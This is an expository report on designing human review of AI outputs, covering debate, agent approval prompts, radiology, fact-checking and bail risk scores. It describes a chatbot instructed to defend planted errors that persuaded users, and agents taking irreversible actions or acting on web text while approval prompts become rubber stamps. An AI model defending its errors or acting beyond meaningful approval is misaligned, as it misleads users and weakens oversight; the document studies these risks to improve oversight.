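*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the older experiment by Tufano and colleagues when it warns against trusting machine reviews too much. Machine comments are now common. In a survey of 2,590 developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 93% had seen comments from an AI review bot on changes they were reviewing.

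### One-sided advice and debate

A critique usually argues one side, so a reviewer who doubts it could ask a second model to argue the opposite. Researchers test this idea by comparing "consultancy" with debate. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer the experimenters assigned, which may be wrong, and a human judge can usually question the model. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks an answer.

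Debate did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. The judges' accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant.

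The rise after debate is weak evidence that debate helps. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so these judges may have done no better than guessing. They also started so far below 50% that their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. The consultancy group started at about 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of this size. The COVID-19 study is stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy.

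Neither result shows that a reviewer should prefer debate to advice from a good model. Carro and colleagues' consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so its good and bad influence would tend to cancel out. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time when an adviser argues for the right answer and 30% when it argues for the wrong one. They would be right 50% of the time with an adviser that is right half the time, and 66% with one that is right 90% of the time. If judges are right 58% of the time with debate, debate is better only when the adviser would be right less than 70% of the time.

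One-sided advice is riskier when reviewers have come to trust the adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made language models, but not human advisers, more persuasive. The human advisers also had the clearest "truth advantage", meaning they persuaded people more often when arguing for the truth.

Earlier research reviewed by Carro and colleagues suggests that debate tends to beat consultancy when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't, because each can quote what the other leaves out. When the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate does not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. This may be partly why debate made no clear difference in the DeepMind fact-checking study. For debate to help, the debaters also need to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.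 Even then, a judge may choose the more skilful argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) investigates this by adding rhetorical tricks to one side of debates with known answers.

When reviewers are checking a model's output, debate suits narrow questions. Two models can argue about whether the function could ever open a file outside "/safedir", and the reviewer can test their examples. "Is this a good program?" is much harder to debate, and the debate won't alert the reviewer to a problem that neither model mentions. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer a related one. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. The difference was not statistically significant, although the paper describes the benefit as transferring. A debate about the path check may therefore do little to help with the rest of the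 review.

Combining several people's verdicts produced the highest accuracy in these experiments, and weighted voting raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is a reason to collect each reviewer's verdict before showing them anyone else's, because votes add less information when people copy one another.

### Criteria that change during the review

The staged screen relies on the reviewer knowing what she wants before she sees the work. There is some evidence that thinking about the task first goes with better review. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chatbot that made planted errors. They ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, while software logged their clicks, scrolling and typing. The researchers grouped similar stretches of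 behaviour and compared them with how many of the errors ended up in people's answers. (For the ranking task, they compared scores with and without the chatbot.)

In the article and trip tasks, people who read the instructions carefully at the start tended to over-rely less on the chatbot, and no group with high over-reliance showed this careful reading. Several of the careful readers said they had formed a rough idea of the answer before they used the chatbot. In the trip task, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted.

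Another group hesitated, asked the chatbot about their doubts, and then accepted its wrong answer. One participant said they had discussed the disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, so one without that instruction might have admitted them more often. But a model's defense of its own work is one-sided advice and can't replace checking another source.

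These are only correlations. Careful people may both read instructions and catch errors. If so, making a careless person write criteria might change little. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict who will over-rely, so an employer shouldn't use these signs to judge individual reviewers.

A stronger objection is that people often work out what they want only after seeing an output. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people revise their criteria after seeing a model's outputs. For example, the reviewer of the file function might notice that its error message reveals the full path of the forbidden file. She had not thought to ask for error messages that hide the path, but she is right to want them. A screen that locked her criteria would prevent her from adding this requirement.

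The opposite danger is that the reviewer changes her criteria to fit the work. If she wrote that the function must log refusals and then finds that it doesn't, she may decide that logging never mattered. Nobody could tell from the final review alone whether she had learned something or lowered her standards.

A possible compromise is to let the reviewer change any criterion but record each change, along with the old wording, the reason, and the output that prompted it. Additions are usually harmless. If she drops or weakens a criterion just after an output fails it, the change deserves a second look, perhaps from a colleague. When she reviews many outputs, the screen should also list those she judged under the old wording, since she may need to check them again. This design is sensible but untested. It takes extra time, so it probably suits long or expensive reviews better than quick ones.

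Reviewers working in a group may also each develop different criteria. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They had no precise standard for a good answer, and their feedback was inconsistent. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and judged it the opposite way in another. By the end, the tutors were asking for shared guidance.

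In week nine, Faas and colleagues made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written. The tutors liked filtering and sharing most but remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference. They had only about three weeks with the new interface, and the study measured their experience, not how many bad answers they caught. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone in charge still has to decide what the assistant should do. Similarly, a log of changed criteria can show that two tutors now want different things, but not which of them is right.

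### Approval prompts for software agents

An agent is a model that can act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* warns that a coding tool without proper restrictions can change files, install software or run commands as a side effect of the change it proposes. By the time a reviewer reads the finished code, those actions have already happened. Many agents therefore ask for approval before they act.

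Suppose an agent that is freeing up disk space wants to delete a folder. A prompt that asks only "Allow cleanup?" gives the reviewer nothing to review. Before she approves something irreversible, she needs to see:

- the exact command and the full location of everything it will delete
- how many files that is, and whether other programs use them
- whether there is a backup, and how to restore it
- what prompted the action, such as her own instruction or text the agent found on a web page

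Ordinary software should produce as much of the information about an agent's proposed action as possible, because a model that has misunderstood its task may also misdescribe what it is about to do. An agent's claim that a deletion is safe is a model answer, so the interface can hide it until the reviewer has looked at the facts.

Even a good prompt may stop working if it appears too often. Suppose the agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer will see a harmful request about once every ten days. Until then, approving without reading gives the right result every time and saves her effort, so she can easily form the habit.

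Her approval rate would barely reveal this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests and one who never read them would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, an organisation has to look at how long she spends on risky requests, or plant test requests that she ought to refuse. Faas and colleagues argue that when people routinely approve everything, the approval step provides no oversight.

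Human review can become minimal when agents produce a lot of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public records of proposed code changes in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. These records cover code reviews, not clicks on agents' prompts. AI-written changes were typically less likely to get a formal review from another person, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Among changes by "fleet operators", the paper's term for the contributors who showed the most evidence of automation, fewer than 30% got such a review, and only 3–7% had any human comments on specific lines.

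The gap between AI-written and other changes disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines also fell for every kind of change. The paper suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but this rate would also fall if changes got longer and reviewers wrote the same number of comments on each.

One remedy is to ask the reviewer less often. An agent can work freely on a copy of the files, where a mistake does little harm, and stop only before it deletes the originals, sends a message or spends money. The reviewer can also turn some of her criteria into rules that the software enforces, such as never deleting a file less than 30 days old. The tutors found the work repetitive and suggested grouping similar conversations so that they could comment on them together. Grouping is riskier for an agent's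 actions because a reviewer can easily miss one harmful deletion in a list of 50 routine ones, so each irreversible action should still have its own approval prompt.

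## Reviewers chosen for their expertise

A hospital that asks a radiologist to review a model's readings usually wants knowledge that the model lacks. She may know something about the patient or recognise a disease that the model tends to miss. The review succeeds if it leads to better final decisions, so the designer has to consider whether the screen makes her more or less likely to use that knowledge.

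Suppose a chest X-ray shows a hazy patch. The patch is probably pus from pneumonia, and a model that sees only the image rates pneumonia as likely. But the patient's notes record no cough, which makes cancer more likely because the patch could be blood. The radiologist can apply her knowledge if she reads the notes and gives them proper weight. If the screen opens with "pneumonia: 80%", she may make up her mind before reading them.

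### Radiologists with and without the model

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They read chest X-rays in four conditions: the image alone, with the model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes.

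The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and used only the image. It estimated the probability that the patient had each possible problem. The researchers created the answer key by averaging the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists.

In the largest version of the experiment, 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 assessed every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the model and then assessed them again with it. The two smaller versions let the researchers compare each radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the model.

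The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but did not make them more accurate on average. It also made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Some of that gain may come from how the answer key was made, because the five experts who produced it had also read the history.

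Gains in some cases and losses in others roughly cancelled out in the average. Predictions helped when the model was confident that a problem was absent and did harm when the model was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. A formula that combined the radiologists' and the model's estimates well would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, so each set of estimates contained useful information that the other lacked.

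### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two errors. The radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own judgments even though both were based on the same X-ray.

As an example of the second error, suppose 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a hazy patch that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, so her odds rise to 6 to 4, or 60%. The model's prediction is also 60%, based on the same patch and nothing else. It gives her no new evidence, so she should stay at 60%. If she counts it as a separate finding, she multiplies her odds by six again, gets 36 to 4, and ends at 90%.

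The overlap can even lead her to revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the model's estimate is 40%, and it reflects everything she saw in the image plus a sign she missed that counts against pneumonia. She should come down from 60% to 40%. But 40% is twice the usual rate, so on its own it looks like evidence for pneumonia. If she treats it as independent, she will multiply her odds by about 2.7 and go up to 80%.

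The researchers describe how radiologists combine the two sources with this formula:

log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the model's evidence) + d · log(her own odds)

The strength of the model's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply her odds, and someone who reasons correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. The best-fitting version measured that strength as if the model's evidence were independent, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. With those weights, the radiologist in the last example would end at about 65%. Her distrust of the model reduces the error from double counting, so persuading her to trust it more, without changing anything else, would make her estimate worse in this case.

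Double counting would point the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments, and there the predictions increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 52.4%, it would point the right way but exaggerate the model's evidence, and the error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining quarter, it would not exaggerate the evidence, and the error fell by 9.5 points. Averaged over all assessments, the predictions had almost no effect on the error.

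The radiologists had been told that the model used only the X-ray, so repeating this on the screen probably won't solve the problem. A reviewer-first screen could record her 60% and then calculate how far the model's prediction should move it. The experiment didn't test such a screen, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that people might report their views strategically if a system were going to combine them with the model's prediction. For example, a radiologist who expected the system to dilute her estimate might exaggerate it.

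The researchers also calculated who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. For lung opacities such as the hazy patch, the model should decide nearly every case if a missed one costs less than $100. If a missed case costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the model's prediction.

Many hospitals can't let a model decide alone. The results suggest that these hospitals might show only the predictions that confidently rule out a problem, and hide the uncertain ones. Radiologists could still infer from a missing prediction that the model had not ruled out the problem, so this display would need its own test.

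### When to leave a case to the model

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) propose a general way to divide the work in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026. Suppose people have to decide whether statements are true, and a calibrated model gives each statement a probability x of being true. V(x) is the chance that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. A model deciding alone would choose the likelier answer, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is therefore to automate a case when:

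V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

A reviewer who reasoned perfectly would never fall below that line, because she could always copy the model. If V(x) is below it, reviewers are using the model's probability badly.

The method is attractive because an organisation can estimate V(x) from one design, in which people see the model's probability in every case, and then predict how well other designs would work. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on how likely the statement is to be true given what the screen shows, and not on how the screen presents this information or which cases the system has removed.

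In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The screen showed the statement, the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave of it being true, a link to a Google search and a slider for the participant's own probability. GPT-4o had no internet access. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy.

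If the model gives a statement a 50% chance of being true, the model alone would be right 50 times in 100, while people were right about 62 times, so a person should decide. If it gives a statement a 24% chance, it would call the statement false and be right 76 times in 100. People who see the 24% are expected to be right about 73 times, so the model should decide. People and the model are equally accurate at 33% and 69%, so people should decide the statements in between.

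### What the probability adds to the screen

The researchers then tested five designs on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements with each design. The predictions in the table come from the first experiment.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | No probability for the statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
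| People decide every case | The model's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Model decides confident cases | No probability for the statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Model decides confident cases | The model's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

People who saw no probability for the statement still knew the share of true statements in the set they would judge. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time.

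When people had to decide every case, showing them the model's probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. When the model decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing them the probability raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The probability is most useful when it is close to 0% or 100%, and those are the cases the model now decides. Telling people that a statement has a 55% rather than a 60% chance of being true doesn't help them much.

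A designer therefore needs to know who will decide the cases where the model is confident before choosing what to display. If people must decide every case, the model's probability is worth showing, and three broad levels may work as well as an exact figure. If the model can decide the confident cases itself, the designer can leave its probability off the rest with almost no loss. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, sending people only the doubtful sentences also helped, although the most useful thing to show them was the evidence the model had found.

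### Less effort and too much confidence

People spent about 40% less time on statements that the model rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. When they decided every case, showing them the model's probability cut the share of statements for which they opened the Google search from about 42% to 37%.

This reduced effort did little harm. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that it made people's own evidence 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer when the model's probability was below 25%, and made almost no difference at higher probabilities.

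Participants' overconfidence in their own evidence hurt accuracy more than their distrust of the model did. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. The researchers estimate that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the distrust would raise it by only 0.1.

The radiologists seem to have had the opposite problem. In the same formula, they put a weight of 0.26 on the model's evidence and 0.87 on their own, compared with 0.8 and 1.6 for the fact-checkers. Perhaps professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is only a guess, because the tasks were so different.

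The obvious remedies, feedback and advance information about the model, do not look promising. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement and were still overconfident. The radiologists studied the model's test results and 50 example predictions before they started, but still gave the model too little weight.

### With a much better model

GPT-4o is now old, so the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. They collected its probabilities for 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to them as they had to GPT-4o's.

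With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86.4% of the time. The best design still sends 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, but its gain over letting the model decide everything falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people saw the model's probability and decided every case, accuracy would be 83.0%, so requiring human decisions would now make the results worse.

Even the 0.4 points may overstate people's contribution. Participants could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, which presumably helped them with the statements on which its confidence was low. GPT-5.6 Sol has already searched the web, so the statements on which its confidence is still low may be hard for people too.

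Flaws in the answer key are also starting to limit what such a test can measure. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12, even though Wikipedia statements are unusually easy to label. An organisation can't estimate V(x) without knowing which decisions were right, and in medicine it may have to rely on other experts' opinions, as the radiology experiment did.

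### What the rule can miss about experts

The fact-checkers were members of the public with no special knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviewers who have information the model lacks. V(x) averages over all cases with the same x, so it can hide the few in which such information matters most.

Suppose the model is 95% confident that a treatment is best, and physicians who see such predictions are right 94% of the time. The rule would automate all these cases, including the earlier example of the patient who will refuse a blood transfusion, whose physician knows that the treatment is impossible. The method would let a hospital avoid this by estimating V(x) separately for patients whose notes contain information that the model never received, but each group needs enough cases.

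The experiment also had no reviewer-first design. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky argue that collecting people's views would add little, because a formula that combined participants' probabilities with the model's reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for their best design. But those participants had already seen the model's probability. The formula could partly correct for the model's influence on them, but it could not supply facts they would have found had they searched harder. The gain from collecting people's views could be larger with experts, who have more to add.

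### Whether expertise protects against wrong advice

Experts resist wrong advice somewhat better than other people. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% of the public's. People who saw no suggestion made fewer mistakes on these questions, so the wrong suggestions still misled some tutors.

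Medical reviews report similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis experiment in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than others do. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

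A reviewer who ignores all advice will also resist wrong advice. According to earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts tend to reject good recommendations, while novices tend to accept bad ones. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. This is a problem for screens that ask for the reviewer's judgment before showing the model's answer. Consistent with this, the veterinary radiologists rarely revised their provisional judgments.

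Experts may therefore gain little from a good model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. The specialists may have had less to learn or ignored useful suggestions. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now outdated, but the trial shows that physicians with access to a model can still perform much worse than the model alone.

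Seniority is also a poor guide to who will benefit. In the radiology experiment, 48% of the radiologists performed better on average with the model's predictions. According to later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor accuracy without the model reliably predicted who gained. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more, so a hospital may learn more from comparing reviewers' confidence with their results than from their job titles.

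### Whether constant help erodes skill

Experts who always work with a model may lose some of the skill they were chosen for. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. It was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

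In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
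|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (100–1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group performed significantly differently after using it than before. Most of the apparent lasting improvement in the 36.3% figure disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, because those who found fewer polyps did little of the work in the last phase.

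The Norwegian results are evidence against a loss as large as the one in the earlier study, though a smaller loss remains possible. The earlier study's fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is an odds ratio of about 0.73. The Norwegian 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratio comparing after with before were 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones, so both exclude 0.73. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different kinds of polyp.

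Most of the Norwegian doctors also used the software for only about 100 colonoscopies, and the busiest for about 300. That may be too few to weaken a habit built over years. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the software was removed, so their later results are weak evidence of each doctor's individual performance. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

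Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI. A hospital could turn the model off for a small random share of cases and watch for a decline in performance on them over the years. Those patients would lose any benefit the model brings. In the case of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, the model increased how often they found a polyp by almost eight percentage points. For tasks such as reading X-rays, the hospital can avoid this loss by testing its experts without the model on old images with known diagnoses.

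## Reviewers with authority to use discretion

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to weigh the chance that he will miss a court date against the harm that jail would do to him and his family. No rule or score settles that question, so she has to use discretion. Caseworkers also use discretion when they decide whether to investigate a family, as do admissions officers when they choose a class of students.

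Departing from the model is therefore not necessarily an error. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court. A judge could accept that estimate and still release him because he is the only person looking after a small child and she thinks the risk is worth taking.

Accuracy can also be misleading because the model may be predicting an official's decision. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that predicts whether a child will enter out-of-home care within two years. Caseworkers who always agreed with such a tool might only be repeating their predecessors' decisions, including the prejudiced ones.

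Careful consideration and consistency between similar cases are better tests of a reviewer's discretion than accuracy, but outcomes still matter. If a judge's departures from the model's recommendations lead to more missed court dates without sparing anyone hardship, she is using her discretion badly.

### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction estimates what will happen, such as a 30% chance that a defendant will miss a court date. A recommendation, such as "detain", also depends on how bad each result would be. Let p be the chance that he misses court if released, M the harm of a missed date and D the harm of detention. If detention would certainly get him to court, it is worthwhile only when:

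p × M > D, or p > D / M

A judge who thinks a missed court date is four times as harmful as detention should detain anyone whose predicted risk of missing court is above 25%, while a judge who thinks it is only twice as harmful should use a threshold of 50%. Both can accept the same 30% prediction and reach opposite decisions.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, separates scoring from recommendation. It scores defendants the same way everywhere, using their age and eight facts about their criminal history. Each jurisdiction then turns the scores into a recommendation using its own rules, which reflect local values.

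Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score also leaves out what intervention would achieve. Cash bail might prevent one defendant from committing a crime, make no difference to another, and make someone else more likely to offend. If q is the risk that remains after the court intervenes, the condition becomes:

(p − q) × M > D

By this rule, a defendant whose risk would fall from 30% to 5% is a better candidate for intervention than one whose risk would fall from 40% to 38%, even though the first defendant's score is lower.

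### One bail case on three screens

Suppose a judge has to decide from a file whether to release a 20-year-old charged with shoplifting or to require cash bail that he can't afford. A tool estimates a 30% chance that he will miss court. The estimate would have been 20% if he hadn't missed a court date last year. The court's policy is to recommend cash bail above 25%. The file contains two facts that the tool doesn't use: he was in hospital on the day he missed court, and he looks after his younger sister.

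The prediction-only screen shows "30% chance of missing a court date" above the file. The judge still has to decide whether 30% is too high. But because the screen puts a number on that risk and not on the harm to the defendant's sister, the judge may give the risk more weight than she otherwise would.

The recommendation-first screen opens with "Cash bail recommended". The reviewer is then likely to ask whether she has a good enough reason to depart from the recommendation, although it depends on a 25% threshold, a policy choice that she can't see. Releasing the defendant also becomes riskier for her, because if he fails to appear, the record will show that she went against the recommendation.

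With the reasons-first screen, she reads the file and records her reasons before seeing the prediction or the recommendation. She writes that the hospital stay explains the missed date, that jail would leave his sister without a carer, and that she would release him with reminders. The screen then shows the tool's output and the facts behind it. She sees that the missed date, which she has already addressed, accounts for 10 of the 30 points. If she had written only that he seemed unreliable, the comparison might lead her to reconsider. But this screen takes longer, and she may defend a hasty view because she wrote it down.

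### Whether a score changes the weight people give to risk

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested the worry about the prediction-only screen with 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers. Some considered whether to release defendants before trial, and others considered government home-improvement loans meant to help people on low incomes. Green and Chen randomly chose who saw a risk score, which came without a recommendation.

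A score can change how risky someone seems and how much that risk affects the decision. To separate these effects, Green and Chen asked a quarter of the participants to estimate risk and the rest to make decisions. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk the deciders perceived. The table compares decisions at the same perceived risk. The detention figures are calculated from the published regression.

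| | No score shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Detention, perceived risk 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Detention, perceived risk 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Loan rejection, perceived risk 30% | 9% | 19% |

In the bail task, the score made people more lenient towards defendants who seemed low-risk and harsher towards those who seemed high-risk. The overall detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. But Green and Chen estimate from simulations that the change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between black and white defendants' detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

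In the loan task, the score reduced average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet people rejected about as many applicants as before (23.1% compared with 22.1%). Simulations suggest that rejections would have fallen to about 15% if the score had changed only people's risk estimates. Participants didn't seem to notice that they were weighing risk differently, and those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

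The researchers assigned the scores at random, so the experiment shows that the scores changed people's decisions. Why they did so is less certain, because no participant gave both an estimate and a decision. The loan deciders may have turned down the riskiest fifth of applicants, whatever the percentages. Because the score had lowered everyone's estimates, this would look like greater caution. In the bail task, the score may have made people's estimates more alike, which would tie decisions more closely to the average estimate even if nobody cared more about risk. The participants were also laypeople, without professional habits to protect them or careers at stake.

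### Judges with risk scores

In Utah, judges made their first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. Imai and colleagues ran a trial there in which judges received the PSA and its recommendation for a randomly selected group of defendants. The table, calculated from the paper's figures for 9,855 cases, shows how often judges released people without cash bail.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
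|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 20% | 28% |
| PSA did not recommend release | 15% | 16% |

Because cases were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the tool increased releases, almost entirely in cases where it recommended release. Judges who saw that recommendation still required cash bail about 72% of the time. The trial may understate the tool's influence, because the same judges handled both groups and could have applied what they learned from the tool to cases without it.

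An earlier trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide at a hearing. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed the trial. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing little overall effect on judges' decisions. A score may matter less when a judge can also listen to the people in court, but the two places differed in other ways too.

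These trials gave judges the scores and the recommendation together. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates their effects using a natural experiment in Kentucky. Judges there already saw risk scores when the state added recommendations for cases below a cut-off in June 2011. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Better predictions can't explain the change, because the judges already had the scores. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. If so, it affects their incentives as well as their beliefs.

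*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A court that treats agreement with the tool as a sign of good judgment could therefore reward judges for protecting themselves.

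The clearest example of a departure based on values comes from Virginia, which added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just either side of the cut-off for a recommendation to divert. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so the recommendation probably caused the difference, at least for defendants near the cut-off. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

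Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. They found no overall change in the incarceration of nonviolent offenders and no robust fall in reoffending. These results can be read as causal only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

One reason is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores. The tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones, and a simulation put the figure at 15 points if judges had fully complied. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young. A test based on reoffending would count the judges' leniency as mistakes, yet courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.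 Better predictions can't settle whether the judges were right, because that depends on how young people should be punished.

### Caseworkers and admissions officers

Officials may also depart from a score because they can tell it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-abuse hotline where a software fault made the tool display some incorrect scores. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, call workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had presumably noticed something in the call or the family's records that didn't fit. In a follow-up, Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) found that decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after its introduction, so the workers weren't simply ignoring it. The comparison is a natural experiment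 only if the cases with incorrect scores were otherwise similar to the rest.

Later studies found smaller effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where the software could show a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they found that access to the score made teams less likely to take up low-risk reports and led them to use a less intrusive kind of investigation for some of the cases they did take up. The effects were modest and faded over time. These estimates are causal if the difference between mornings and afternoons would otherwise have stayed the same.

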